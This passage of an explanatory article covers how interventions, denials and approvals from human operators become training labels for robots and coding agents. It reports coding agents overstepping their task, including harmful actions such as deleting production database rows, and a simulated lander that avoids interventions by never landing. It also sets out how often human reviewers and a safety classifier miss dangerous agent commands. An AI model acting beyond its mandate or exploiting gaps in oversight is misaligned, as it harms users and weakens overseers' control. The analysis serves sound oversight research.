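B is an arbitrary cutoff, which the researchers set to 0. The last constraint solves the naive rule's problem with takeover frames by ranking the operator's action as the best one available without implying that she was in a good situation.

Training penalizes each broken constraint by the amount of the violation. If the human stayed silent while the robot drove straight on, and the model assigns that action a cost of 0.3, the penalty is 0.3, whereas a cost of −0.2 brings no penalty. These penalties are convex in Q, which makes the problem much easier to solve than minimizing the number of violations.

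The developer still has to choose how many moments before a takeover count as bad. In their driving tests, Spencer and colleagues used the last 15 steps. They based this on how far ahead the car plans. A car heading for a wall has usually been planning to go there for 15 steps, much longer than the operator's reaction time. They could also have labeled the start of the operator's recovery as a bad situation, but found this unnecessary with a skilled driver.

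A robot that only copies the operator's recoveries can keep making the mistake that led to them, as a small example in *Expert Intervention Learning* shows. A robot comes to a junction where turning left leads to trouble. Each time it turns left, the operator takes over and shows it the way out. HG-DAgger, which learns only from the actions operators take while in control, can learn the way out perfectly and still turn left every time. Expert Intervention Learning also labels the left turn as bad, so the robot learns to turn right.

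#### The guarantee

The robot trains in rounds. In each round it drives, the operator intervenes when necessary, and the method refits Q to all the data so far. After N rounds there are N versions of the robot, and at least one of them satisfies

$$
\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d_\theta}\big[\ell(s,a,\theta)\big] \;\le\; \varepsilon_N + \gamma_N .
$$

The left side is that version's average penalty in the situations its own driving leads to. On the right, ε_N is the average penalty over all N rounds of the best single version chosen in hindsight, and γ_N, the regret, is how much worse the actual sequence of versions did on average. The bound holds because the best of the N versions has a penalty no higher than their average, which is at most ε_N + γ_N by the definition of regret. With suitable penalties, γ_N shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N.

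The guarantee matters because a robot that learns from someone else's driving can fail badly in situations its own mistakes create. But ℓ measures penalties on inferred labels, not real faults. If the operator misses a fault, the method labels it good enough, and a robot that repeats it can incur zero penalty. More rounds do not help if she keeps missing the same fault.

#### The driving results

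Spencer and colleagues tested the method on a one-tenth-scale car that had to take a sharp right turn without hitting anything. The table shows how much data each method needed before the car did this consistently, and how jerkily it steered after 24 rounds.

| Method | Moments under the operator's control | All moments | Jerkiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying full demonstrations | Over 1,680 (never succeeded) | Over 1,680 | 0.0090 |
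| HG-DAgger | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 |
| Expert Intervention Learning | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 |
| Human driver | – | – | 0.0114 |

Expert Intervention Learning, which also learns from the operator's silence, produced smoother driving than HG-DAgger but needed twice as much data to learn to avoid collisions. The HG-DAgger car weaved, probably because it had learned mostly from abrupt rescues, while the other car had also learned from long stretches of steady driving that nobody interrupted. In simulation, where the researchers could define the operator's standards exactly, Expert Intervention Learning was also more efficient.

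The simulations also tested different kinds of operator. When the operator intervened at the slightest error, the car saw few situations that its own driving had caused, and training took much more of her time. When she was very tolerant, the car got almost no corrections and failed to learn. The researchers also used an automated expert that scored similar-looking situations in a racing game very inconsistently. The learner improved quickly at first and then stopped improving. The researchers suggest that a novice human could have the same effect.

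#### Avoiding interventions without doing the task

Even if every silent moment was acceptable, a robot may not be able to learn its goal from silence. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, trained a simulated lunar lander with a supervisor that stopped it whenever it descended too fast near the ground. Under a method that only minimizes interventions, the lander learned to stay away from the ground, so the supervisor never needed to stop it, but it also never landed.

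A policy's intervention rate is the average chance of an intervention over the situations and actions it produces. Many policies can tie for the lowest rate, and interventions alone cannot distinguish them. If the supervisor steps in whenever the robot differs from the best policy, only that policy has a rate of zero, but if she intervenes only to stop one bad action in one situation, nearly every policy can reach zero.

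Pronovost and colleagues break the tie by penalizing the robot both for interventions and for departing from the policy it started with. Their lander learned to land with this method, which also continued to work in simulations with late, missed and needless interventions. The method that only minimizes interventions performed worse when they came late. Pronovost and colleagues' method needs a starting policy that already contains something useful about the task, and they did not test it with human operators.

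### MILE: silence as a choice

Expert Intervention Learning has a sharp boundary between acceptable and unacceptable behavior, but a real operator may let a small error pass because taking over is a nuisance. *MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) treats both intervening and staying silent as choices the operator makes with some probability. In its example, a robot moves quickly towards a jar at the edge of a countertop, and a person is more likely to step in if the jar is glass than if it is plastic.

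In their model, the operator compares the action a that she would take with the action a′ that she expects from the robot. She decides before seeing what the robot does. If Q(s, a) is now the benefit of an action rather than its cost, the probability that she intervenes is

$$
P(\text{intervene} \mid s, a) = \Phi\big(Q(s,a) - \mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\hat\pi}[Q(s,a')] - c\big).
$$

Here π̂ is her mental model of the robot, c is the effort of taking over, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. Suppose c is 2 and her own action is better by 3 than what she expects from the robot. She then intervenes with probability Φ(3 − 2), or 84%. The probability falls to 50% if her advantage is 2, and to about 2% if she has no advantage.

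The developer does not know Q. Korkmaz and Bıyık get around this by assuming that people choose better actions exponentially more often, so that the difference in benefit between two actions equals the difference in the logarithms of their probabilities. Writing π_h for the human's policy, and averaging over the actions she might choose, they get

$$
P(\text{intervene} \mid s) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_h}\Big[\Phi\big(\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\hat\pi}[\ln \pi_h(a\mid s) - \ln \pi_h(a'\mid s)] - c\big)\Big].
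$$

One neural network represents π_h and another represents π̂. Training adjusts both so that the formula predicts when the operator did and did not intervene. It also adjusts π_h to make the actions she took more likely. The finished robot uses π_h as its policy, and the developer discards the mental model.

Every silent moment therefore influences the policy somewhat, but silence does not necessarily mean that the robot was right. The operator may have expected the robot to do better than it did, or may have thought the error was not worth the effort of correcting.

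MILE did best or tied for best in all four simulated tasks, using 15 runs in each. However, the simulated operators made decisions using MILE's own formula, which gave it an advantage over the other methods. A test with a real robot arm and person is better evidence. The arm had to fit an eight-sided block through a matching hole, which its starting policy could not do. With MILE, it reached 80% success after four rounds of three runs each, while the other methods barely improved. The starting policy had already learned from 120 human demonstrations, so MILE needed more data than those twelve runs.

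Korkmaz and Bıyık also had ten people supervise the arm. Their formula predicted interventions better than both an ordinary neural network and always guessing "no intervention". Each participant had first watched three runs by the starting policy, which helped make the assumption of an accurate mental model plausible.

The formula uses only the current situation, although people often wait to see whether a robot will recover. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) studied this with data from 120 people who watched a robot arm put shapes into holes and corrected it 3,585 times in 7,435 attempts. A model that used seven features of the arm's motion over time, such as its direction and consistency, predicted the corrections better than one that used only the path's efficiency. The simpler model also had access to the arm's history and was not MILE,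 but the result suggests that one measure of how good an action is doesn't capture everything that makes people step in.

### When the operator was not looking

Expert Intervention Learning requires an operator who notices every unacceptable action almost at once. MILE allows her to tolerate errors but has no term for failing to see them. If she looks at her phone while the robot drops a tomato, training has to account for her silence in some other way. It can underestimate how bad the drop was, or infer that she expected the robot to hold on to the tomato. The second error does less harm because it goes into the mental model, which the developer discards.

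A developer could add attention to the formula by multiplying the probability of an intervention by the probability that the operator was looking. Suppose 10% of actions are faulty, c is 2 as before, and the operator's own action is better than the robot's by 3 when the robot is at fault and by 0 otherwise. If she always watches, 1.8% of silent moments contain a fault. If she watches half the time, 6.1% do. If she never watches, she never intervenes, so the share is 10%, the same as among all actions.

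*Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) tested how late interventions affect these methods. People supervised a simulated car on a busy highway, at a roundabout and at an intersection. Some interventions were late because people failed to react in time or waited to see whether the car would recover. The researchers also introduced delays deliberately by asking people to tolerate larger errors as the car improved.

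For Expert Intervention Learning, the researchers tried windows of 5 and 30 steps before a takeover. Labeling everything in the longer window bad worked poorly because many of those actions were harmless, so they settled on labeling only the moments outside the 30 steps as good. The car still crashed or left the road in every highway run, compared with 85% of runs for HG-DAgger. The researchers blame the assumption that driving is good whenever the human doesn't intervene, which made dangerous driving look acceptable. At the roundabout, though, the car crashed or left the road in 30% of runs, compared with 36% for HG-DAgger, and the two methods were about equal at the intersection.

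Their own method asks the operator how late she was. She does not have to give a time, only one of four levels:

1. The car had made a minor mistake, such as slowing down slightly.
2. It would have crashed within ten steps, or had made some other significant mistake.
3. It needed help immediately.
4. It had already crashed, or she could no longer prevent the crash.

The method treats the level as a threshold α, the amount of accumulated error at which she would step in. It then compares a stretch of driving i that ended in an intervention with a silent stretch j, but only if α for i is at least as high as for j. In that case

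$$
\text{cost}(i) > \alpha_i \ge \alpha_j \ge \text{cost}(j),
$$

so i must have been worse. If an attentive operator stepped in at level 1 and a distracted one stayed silent at level 3, the method draws no conclusion, because the silent stretch may have been the worse of the two.

With these comparisons, 34% of highway runs ended in a crash or off the road. Replacing the operator's own answer with the level requested in advance raised the figure to 58%, though these rougher labels still beat the other methods. The method also needs an extra constraint on the penalty for small deviations from the operator's own actions. Without it, 99% of runs failed.

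The delay may change when the robot is updated, so an old measurement may not hold. Zhu and colleagues expect people to wait longer as they come to trust a better policy. Wang and colleagues report the opposite from an earlier study, in which people stepped in sooner, and sometimes needlessly, when the robot appeared more competent. It is safer to measure the delay again after each major update, by working out when each fault in a new sample occurred.

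| Method | How it treats silence | What happens if the operator looked away |
|---|---|---|
| Sa and colleagues | Good, except shortly before a takeover | It labels missed faults good unless someone marked them by hand |
| Spencer and colleagues | Good enough | It lowers the cost of the missed fault |
| Korkmaz and Bıyık | A choice that depends on the expected benefit and effort of intervening | It wrongly treats the silence as a choice |
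| Zhu and colleagues | Evidence only against interventions at the same or a higher threshold | It draws fewer conclusions, provided the recorded level is right |

For most logs, it is best to use three labels: bad shortly before a takeover, good where there is evidence that the operator was watching and nothing went wrong for some time afterwards, and unknown everywhere else. In a car, a camera that tracks the driver's eyes could provide that evidence. This discards a lot of data, but silent moments are usually plentiful, and a small set of believable "good" labels is more useful than a large set that includes faults nobody saw.

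Coding agents need the same care when they run without asking for approval. When an agent waits for approval, a denial applies to one command, so there is no delay to correct for. But if a programmer returns from lunch and stops an agent after its fortieth command, the mistake may have been the sixth. The fortieth command is then a poor candidate for the "bad" label, and the 39 before it should stay unlabeled until a person or a test finds where the work went wrong.

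## Measuring how often denials and approvals mislabel an action

Even when a permission prompt ties an answer to a single command, the answer can mislabel that command. A programmer may approve a dangerous command without reading it, or deny a harmless one. To measure how often this happens, a developer needs another way to know which commands are dangerous.

### Anthropic's test with a planted command

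Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes such a test. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

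143 testers refused the command, a catch rate of 13.6% with a margin of error of about two percentage points. Testers refused about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Habit and tiredness could explain the drop, but testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest all along. Anthropic does not report whether it chose the position of the planted command at random.

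It is hard to say how well the 13.6% carries over to ordinary work. The testers had no code of their own to lose, and some may have thought that nothing in a test environment could do much harm. On the other hand, they knew they were being evaluated and the command was clearly dangerous, which should have made refusals more likely. Anthropic also doesn't report how often the same testers refused harmless commands, so the false-alarm rate is unknown.

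Anthropic has an interest in the result, because it published the study to justify replacing permission prompts, by default, with "auto mode", in which a classifier decides what to block. The classifier stopped 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that the testers approved, while the testers blocked only 6 that it allowed. Anthropic's earlier engineering post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, was more cautious. It reported that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases of the agent overstepping, and Anthropic conceded there that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who checks every command carefully. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI tools, accepts that people stop reading prompts, but he asks for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims, chiefly its separate claim that auto mode resists instructions planted by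 attackers.

In production, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% Anthropic reported in the engineering post. Anthropic reads this as a sign that many people approve by reflex, but the rate alone isn't enough to show that. If one command in 500 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer who objected to nothing else would approve 99.8%.

A better clue comes from plans, the outlines that Claude presents before starting a piece of work. The same users reject 39% of them, so they are clearly willing to say no. But a plan gives them more to disagree with than a routine command does, so the gap between 39% and 3% doesn't measure inattention either.

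### The arithmetic for 100,000 prompts

Purity also depends on how common dangerous commands are, and nobody has published that rate for Claude Code. Suppose that 200 of 100,000 prompts ask about a dangerous command. Users would deny 27 of those 200 at the testers' catch rate. The production denial rate of 3% gives 3,000 denials in total, so the other 2,973 are of harmless commands. The second column of figures repeats the calculation with ten times as many dangerous commands.

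| | 200 dangerous | 2,000 dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous, denied | 27 | 272 |
| Harmless, denied | 2,973 | 2,728 |
| Dangerous, approved | 173 | 1,728 |
| Harmless, approved | 96,827 | 95,272 |
| Purity of "denied" as a label for danger | 0.9% | 9.1% |
| Purity of "approved" as a label for safety | 99.8% | 98.2% |

This is an illustration, not an estimate, because it combines the catch rate of paid testers in an artificial environment with the denial rate of people doing their own work.

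With 200 dangerous commands, the "approved" label is correct 99.8% of the time, but approval raises the probability that a command is safe only from 99.80% to 99.82%. The "denied" label is usually wrong, yet it carries more information, since a denied command is about four and a half times as likely to be dangerous as a command picked at random. A detector's training data built from these labels would contain 27 dangerous commands correctly marked "dangerous", 2,973 safe commands wrongly marked "dangerous", and 173 dangerous commands wrongly marked "safe".

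The factor of four and a half is the catch rate divided by the overall denial rate (0.136/0.03). For even half of the denied commands to be dangerous, 11% of the commands Claude asks about would have to be dangerous, which seems far too many for ordinary programming.

Even if real users caught all 200 dangerous commands, their 3,000 denials would be only 6.7% pure, so "denied" would be a poor label whether or not the testers behaved like real programmers. But the number of dangerous commands among the approvals does depend on how well the testers represent real users, and would be 20 instead of 173 if real users caught 90% of them.

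Anthropic has some direct evidence that approvals in real use include serious faults. It had a model grade Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. In 6.3% of the sessions where people approved actions by hand, the agent had done something seriously harmful that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database. The figure for auto mode was 2.4%. Users weren't assigned to the two modes at random, so the difference may partly reflect who uses each mode. Because the sample contains only flagged sessions, neither figure gives the rate among approvals in general.

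Confirmed faults are also scarce. The 52 real cases in Anthropic's engineering post came from sessions in which an employee had denied the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. Anthropic explains that the set is small because Claude has to attempt something dangerous in a real session and someone has to capture and label it. A company that wants thousands of genuine examples of dangerous actions is unlikely to get them from denials alone.

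### Denials as evidence of what users want

Users may still not have wanted the 2,973 harmless commands in the example, in which case their denials are accurate labels for "unwanted".

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about how they answer permission requests. The practitioners' decisions depended on an action's risk and scope, whether it fitted the task, how familiar they were with the agent, and where it was running. Several of these are reasons to refuse a harmless command. The researchers also recommend that permission systems let users distinguish refusing one action from refusing the whole approach. Without that distinction, if a programmer stops a file from being renamed because she dislikes the entire redesign, her refusal is recorded as an objection to the renaming.

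Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as evidence of a stable preference, because the approvals may reflect fatigue.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) measured both kinds of error in the same people. Participants who did not work in software supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. In one group, 34 people each approved or denied 18 actions. Eleven actions were necessary for the tasks the scenario assigned, and seven went beyond them, such as reading the user's bank transactions to help with a travel budget.

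The group denied about 60% of the actions that went beyond the task (142 of 238). They approved 94.1% of the 374 necessary actions, so they wrongly denied 22. Their denials were therefore 87% pure as a label for "outside the task", and their approvals were 79% pure as a label for "within the task". The denials were much purer than in the Claude Code example, mainly because 39% of the actions were faults. If the group's error rates stayed the same but only 0.2% of actions were faults, their denials would be 2% pure.

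The rate also varied widely between actions. Only 21% of the group let the assistant post publicly that the user was travelling, but 88% let it phone the airport to confirm a flight. Nobody had asked for the call, so by Yan's definition 30 of the 34 participants missed a fault. Most of them probably thought the call was a good idea. If the label is meant to mark what users object to, those 30 approvals may all be correct.

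Another group in the experiment first said which kinds of action the assistant should take automatically, ask about or never take. In 56 cases, a participant said "never" about an action beyond the task and later got a prompt for that action. They approved it in 24 of those cases. Some may have changed their minds once they saw the context, and others may have clicked without thinking. The log records an approval either way, so even with the earlier answers, it doesn't show which approvals were mistakes.

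Measuring purity requires a definition of "dangerous". Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, had a language model play three reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about rules, and sort 125 actions by a coding agent. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 of them safe and the cautious one 45. Giving the reviewers different attitudes guaranteed some disagreement, so this doesn't measure how much real people differ. But the same denial can be a false alarm by the pragmatic standard and correct by the cautious one, so a purity figure means little without the standard used to calculate it.

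### Interruptions, complaints and the code that users keep

Users of coding agents also object in ways that no permission prompt records. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had chosen to log their work publicly. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns. In another 45.7%, they let it finish and then objected in their next message by correcting it, rejecting its work or reporting that something was broken. A developer who counted only interruptions would miss about nine in ten of these objections.

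The 45.7% is approximate because a language model classified the messages. On the yes-or-no question of whether a message was pushback, the model agreed with human annotators on 79% of a test set of 100. Pushback is also impure as a label for agent mistakes, because it includes messages from users who changed their minds about what they wanted.

Users interrupted the agent especially often when it had just finished a plan. Finishing a plan was the agent's last action in 14.7% of interrupted turns, but only 0.1% of all its tool calls. Together with the 39% rejection rate for plans, this suggests that users exercise much of their judgement on the direction of the work. Developers may therefore learn more about users' preferences from responses to plans than from responses to individual commands.

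Another common rule treats code as good if the user keeps it. Baumann and colleagues compared every line the agent wrote with what the user finally committed. In "vibe coding" sessions, where the agent wrote at least 99% of the committed code, 65.0% of the agent's lines survived, compared with 55.9% in sessions where human and agent both contributed. Under this rule, the agent did better work in the vibe coding sessions.

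A security scan suggests the opposite. The researchers ran Semgrep, which searches code for known risky patterns, on each project before and after each commit. Vibe coding introduced 0.47 vulnerabilities per 1,000 committed lines, compared with 0.12 where humans wrote all the committed code. The vibe coding rate was about 3.8 times as high as the human rate and 3.2 times as high as the rate in the shared sessions.

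Baumann and colleagues say that the higher survival rate could mean the agent's output was better targeted, or that users examined it less closely. If the second explanation is right, the labeling rule assigns the most "good" labels where people check least. Their data can't show which explanation is right. The scan is also limited, because one Semgrep rule, about build steps whose contents can change without notice, produced a third of all the findings, and because people may choose vibe coding for different kinds of project. The way sessions are classified may also contribute to the gap in survival, since a session counts as shared if the user rewrites much of the agent's code.

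Kept code has the same weakness as an approved command. At 0.47 vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines, about 99.95% of kept lines have no flagged vulnerabilities, but the "kept" label doesn't help a detector find the exceptions.

Deleted code is a cleaner label, at least for whether the user wanted to use that code. The researchers checked 100 deletions by hand, and in 92 the code did not reappear in the commit in any form. In four it came back with few changes, and in the other four the committed code bore some resemblance to it. This kind of check takes little work and measures the label's purity directly, but it can't cover sessions missing from the log. When a user abandoned everything the agent had done, there was no commit and so no record, which means SWE-chat probably lacks many of the most complete rejections.

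### Why people miss rare faults

Anthropic's testers met one dangerous command in a whole session of routine ones. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect and have found in radiology and airport baggage screening. This happens because rarity makes people readier to answer "no", which also reduces false alarms. Some of this shift is sensible, since a doubtful shape in a suitcase would justify a search if half of all suitcases contained a weapon, but is probably harmless if only one in a thousand does.

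An operator's catch rate will therefore probably fall as an AI system improves and its faults become rarer, so a larger share of those faults will be labeled "approved". Her false alarms should become less frequent too, so the purity of her denials could rise or fall.

Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, studied the effect with images of white blood cells, some of them cancerous "blast" cells. In laboratory data from students, individuals missed 51.1% of blasts when blasts made up 10% of the images. Combining seven people's answers by majority vote made the miss rate slightly worse. If three independent reviewers each catch a fault with probability p, the majority catches it with probability

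$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p),$$

which is lower than p whenever p is below 0.5. At the 13.6% catch rate of Anthropic's testers, a majority of three would catch only 5% of dangerous commands. Counting a command as suspect if any of the three refused it would raise the catch rate to 35%, but it would also nearly triple the false alarms. (Real reviewers tend to miss the same things, so extra people would help less than this.)

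The researchers then ran a field experiment with 290 people on DiagnosUs, a platform where users compete for small cash prizes by labeling medical images. Blasts made up 20% of the images that needed labels. The researchers mixed in images with known answers and told participants after each one whether they had been right. Blasts made up 20% of these feedback images for some groups and 50% for the others. Participants who got the balanced feedback missed fewer blasts and raised more false alarms, even though the images that needed labels were equally hard and contained the same share of blasts. The frequency of blasts in the feedback evidently affects how people judge, and a developer can change that frequency.

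Some groups gave a probability instead of a yes or no, which made a second remedy possible. Recalibration converts each stated probability p into a corrected one, f(p):

$$\ln\frac{f(p)}{1-f(p)} = \alpha \ln\frac{p}{1-p} + \beta$$

The images with known answers determine α and β. If people consistently rate blasts too low, β is positive and raises every rating. With α = 1 and β = 1, for example, a rating of 40% becomes 64%, which changes the image's label from healthy to blast.

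Epping and colleagues first recalibrated each person's ratings separately, but this raised individual miss rates in the group with 20% feedback from 35–40% to about 60%. They suggest that each person had seen too few images with known answers for a stable correction, and that individual corrections can overshoot when positives are rare.

They then averaged nine people's recalibrated ratings for each image and recalibrated the averages. In one example from the same group, before this second recalibration, about three quarters of the images with an average rating between 29% and 43% were blasts, and a 50% cutoff missed all of them. Recalibrating the averages reduced the miss rate from about 55% to about 9%, with false alarms at about 3%. Yes-or-no answers from nine people had missed 28% of blasts. Image classifiers trained on the recalibrated averages also missed fewer blasts than those trained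 on the other labels.

Developers can't apply this remedy to a permission log as it stands, because the log holds only one person's yes or no for each command and no known answers. They can apply it when people audit a sample of the log afterwards, because auditors can give probabilities and judge some test cases whose answers the developer already knows. Statistical methods can also allow for label errors when training a detector, but they too need a measured error rate.

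Blast cells are also hard to recognize even for someone who looks carefully, whereas the testers only had to read a clearly dangerous command. Many of them probably approved it without reading it, rather than because they required strong evidence to deny it. If so, their approvals give no information about the command, and correcting their threshold for doubtful cases won't help.

Yan's experiment offers weak evidence that rarity isn't the only reason people miss faults. In a third group, a model approved eight routine actions automatically, so participants saw only ten prompts, seven of them for actions beyond the task. The prevalence effect predicts that they would catch a larger share of these actions than the group who judged all 18, but they caught 54%, compared with about 60%. The evidence is weak because the sessions were short and the difference is small.

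To measure the catch rate of the real users who produce the log, a developer could do what Anthropic did with its testers and occasionally show a fake dangerous command in a real session, block it whatever the user answers, and tell the user afterwards. This would also give users the kind of feedback that reduced misses on DiagnosUs. Nobody in these studies tried such feedback on programmers at work, and it would probably also make users refuse more harmless commands. The fake prompts would have to be rare enough that users tolerate them, and the developer would have to remove them from the log before training on it.

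## Correcting for cases that nobody reviewed or whose outcome was prevented

Planting dangerous commands can measure how people respond to permission prompts, but it can't show what happened in sessions without prompts or what a real command would have done if the user hadn't denied it. Missing either kind of information can bias a model trained on the log, even if every label in the log is true.

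### The filters between an action and a label

An action has to pass at least five filters before a developer can infer a label for it.

| Filter | Example of an action that gets no label |
|---|---|
| Did the software ask for approval? | A command that ran under automatic approval |
| Was anyone watching? | A web agent's purchase while the user was making coffee |
| Did the software log the session? | A robot's movement while its network connection was down |
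| Did the user consent to this use of the data? | Anything an agent did at a law firm that opted out |
| Did the record survive? | A session that the user deleted after it went badly |

These filters remove some kinds of action much more often than others, so the developer's data is unrepresentative as well as smaller.

Several such filters affected Anthropic's study of agent autonomy. Anthropic can follow a Claude Code session from start to finish, but when other companies build agents on its models, it receives separate requests that it can't reliably link into sessions. It also can't see whether a customer's staff review an agent's work afterwards. The study drops groups of actions that come from too few customers, so rare uses don't appear in the results.

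People were less involved when those other companies' agents did harder work. Claude classified 87% of actions on the simplest tasks as having some human involvement, but only 67% of actions on highly complex ones. Anthropic treats these figures as upper bounds because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Labels from interventions will therefore tend to be scarcest on complex tasks.

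The type of intervention also affects which users supply the labels. As noted earlier, experienced users run more sessions with full automatic approval than new users (over 40% against about 20%) and interrupt more turns (about 9% against 5%). Sessions with full automatic approval can't contain denials. If new and experienced users run equal numbers of sessions and turns, new users account for 57% of the sessions that can contain a denial (0.8 out of 0.8 + 0.6), but only 36% of the interruptions (0.05 out of 0.05 + 0.09). Training a detector on interruptions instead of denials would therefore shift the source of most of its labels from new users to experienced ones.

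The mix of experienced and new users can shift in either direction. If existing users gain experience, fewer sessions produce denials even though the agent hasn't changed. But Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026, which would have brought in many beginners.

It is unclear how much individual users change. Claude Code asks for approval by default, so some users may have switched to automatic approval because they always preferred it, and experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. The users who reach 750 sessions are also the ones who liked the product enough to keep using it. A developer can allow for the drift without knowing its cause by recording each user's experience and checking whether the training data has the same mix of experience levels as current users.

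### How a model goes wrong on the rest

Suppose a coding agent runs 10,000 commands, of which 9,000 look routine and 1,000 look risky. Reviewers check a random half of the risky-looking commands, but they check a routine-looking one only when a user complains about it. Ninety of the routine-looking commands are faulty. Users complain about 100 routine-looking commands, of which 60 are faulty and 40 are fine.

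| | Routine-looking | Risky-looking |
|---|---|---|
| All commands | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Faulty | 90 (1%) | 100 (10%) |
| Reviewed | 100 | 500 |
| Faulty among reviewed | 60 (60%) | 50 (10%) |
| Not reviewed | 8,900 | 500 |
| Faulty among not reviewed | 30 (0.3%) | 50 (10%) |

A detector trained on the text of the reviewed commands learns that routine-looking commands are six times as likely to be faulty as risky-looking ones. Among the commands that nobody reviewed, risky-looking ones are about 30 times as likely to be faulty as routine-looking ones, so the detector ranks these unreviewed commands backwards even though the reviewers made no mistakes.

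This is the selective labels problem, defined in *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) as one where earlier human decisions determine which outcomes are observed. X is the input, Y is the true label, and D = 1 is the decision that reveals it. The developer wants P(Y | X) but gets P(Y | X, D = 1) from the data. For routine-looking commands, the first is 1% and the second is 60%.

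The heart models described earlier, which did well among tested patients and worse than chance among untested ones, failed in the same way. Schubert and colleagues found that the result depended heavily on what a model was trained to predict. They trained other models on patients from a hospital in Chongqing and applied them to the untested patients in the original data. Models trained to recognize three types of heart attack that tend to show on a heart tracing scored an AUROC of 0.680 to 0.709. A model trained to recognize unstable angina, which can leave the tracing normal, scored 0.310. In their simulations, the ranking reversed only when both testing was selective and many cases were undetectable from the input.

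A developer can therefore reduce the problem by training the detector to predict something that is visible in the input. The text of a command often shows whether it writes outside the project folder, but not whether a user will complain about it. This approach needs labels that distinguish kinds of fault, and the detector will still miss faults that don't show in the text.

### Outcomes that an intervention prevented

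If a driver brakes and no collision follows, either she prevented one or none was going to happen. The same uncertainty applies to a denied command, because it never ran.

Bail decisions have the same structure. A judge learns whether a defendant returns to court only if she releases him. In the review example, a case got a label only if a reviewer looked at it. Here, it gets one only if someone approves the action, so outcomes are missing for the actions that most worried people.

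Suppose an operator sees 200 commands that delete files. She denies 40 and approves 160, of which 4 destroy something valuable. Training only on the approved commands gives a harm rate of 2.5%. Counting every denial as harmful gives 22% (44 of 200). If 30 of the 40 denied commands would have done harm, the true rate is 17%, but nobody can tell this from the log. Without further assumptions, we can only infer from the log that the rate is between 2%, if every denied command was harmless, and 22%, if every one was harmful.

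An intervention can also change an outcome without fully preventing it. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a social worker visiting a family after a report of child abuse. The visit may make the child safer, so a good outcome doesn't prove that the visit was unnecessary. Similarly, a programmer who interrupts an agent to warn it about a database may prevent mistakes for the rest of the session.

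### Reweighting by the chance of review

The standard correction weights each reviewed case to also represent similar cases that nobody reviewed. If reviewers checked a share e(x) of the cases with input x, each reviewed case with that input gets the weight 1/e(x).

In the 10,000-command example, this weighting works for the risky-looking commands. Reviewers checked half of them, so each reviewed command gets a weight of 2, and the 50 faults found become a correct estimate of 100. The weighting fails badly for the routine-looking commands. Reviewers checked 100 of 9,000, so each reviewed command gets a weight of 90, and the 60 faults found become an estimate of 5,400. The estimated fault rate is still 60%, because weighting by how a command looks doesn't correct for the complaint that led to the review.

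Schubert and colleagues found the same in a simulation where doctors chose whom to test partly on signs that weren't in the model's input. The uncorrected model scored 0.378 among untested people, and reweighting by the recorded input left the score at 0.378. Weights based on each person's true chance of being tested, which took the hidden signs into account, raised it to 0.638. Reweighting therefore assumes that the log contains everything that influenced both the decision to review and the chance of a fault.

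Recording complaints would satisfy this assumption in the example but expose another problem. Reviewers checked all 100 routine-looking commands with a complaint, so each gets a weight of 1. They checked none of the 8,900 without one, so no reviewed case can represent those commands, and their weight would be 1/0, which is undefined.

In statistics, "positivity" is the requirement that every kind of case has some chance of getting a label. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) argues that this requirement rarely holds for selective labels. People don't check cases that seem obvious, so whole categories never get labeled. A model can make predictions for those categories only by extrapolating from others.

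Reweighting is also unreliable when the chance of review is very small. If reviewers check one command in 1,000, reweighting counts a single wrong label 1,000 times. Before reweighting, a developer should list what share of each kind of command was reviewed, and treat the detector as untested on any kind where that share is close to zero.

### Comparing stricter and laxer operators

Operators differ in strictness. A command that a strict operator denies might have run under a laxer one, and so revealed its outcome.

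Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, used such differences to compare judges with a model. They had data on 758,027 people arrested in New York City, where judges decide whether defendants await trial at home or in jail. Cases go largely to whichever judge is working at the time, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants after adjusting for the court and the date.

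The analysis started with the defendants released by the most lenient fifth of judges. Their outcomes were known, so the effect of jailing some of them could be calculated. Stricter judges had a jailing rate 13.0 percentage points higher than the lenient group's and 18.7% fewer failures to appear in court. Jailing defendants in order of the model's predicted risk, highest first, would have achieved the same reduction with an increase of 6.3 points.

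A developer could test a detector in this way by starting with the commands that the laxest reviewers approved. If the detector blocks some of these, the developer can use the log to see how much harm that would have prevented and compare the result with what stricter reviewers achieved.

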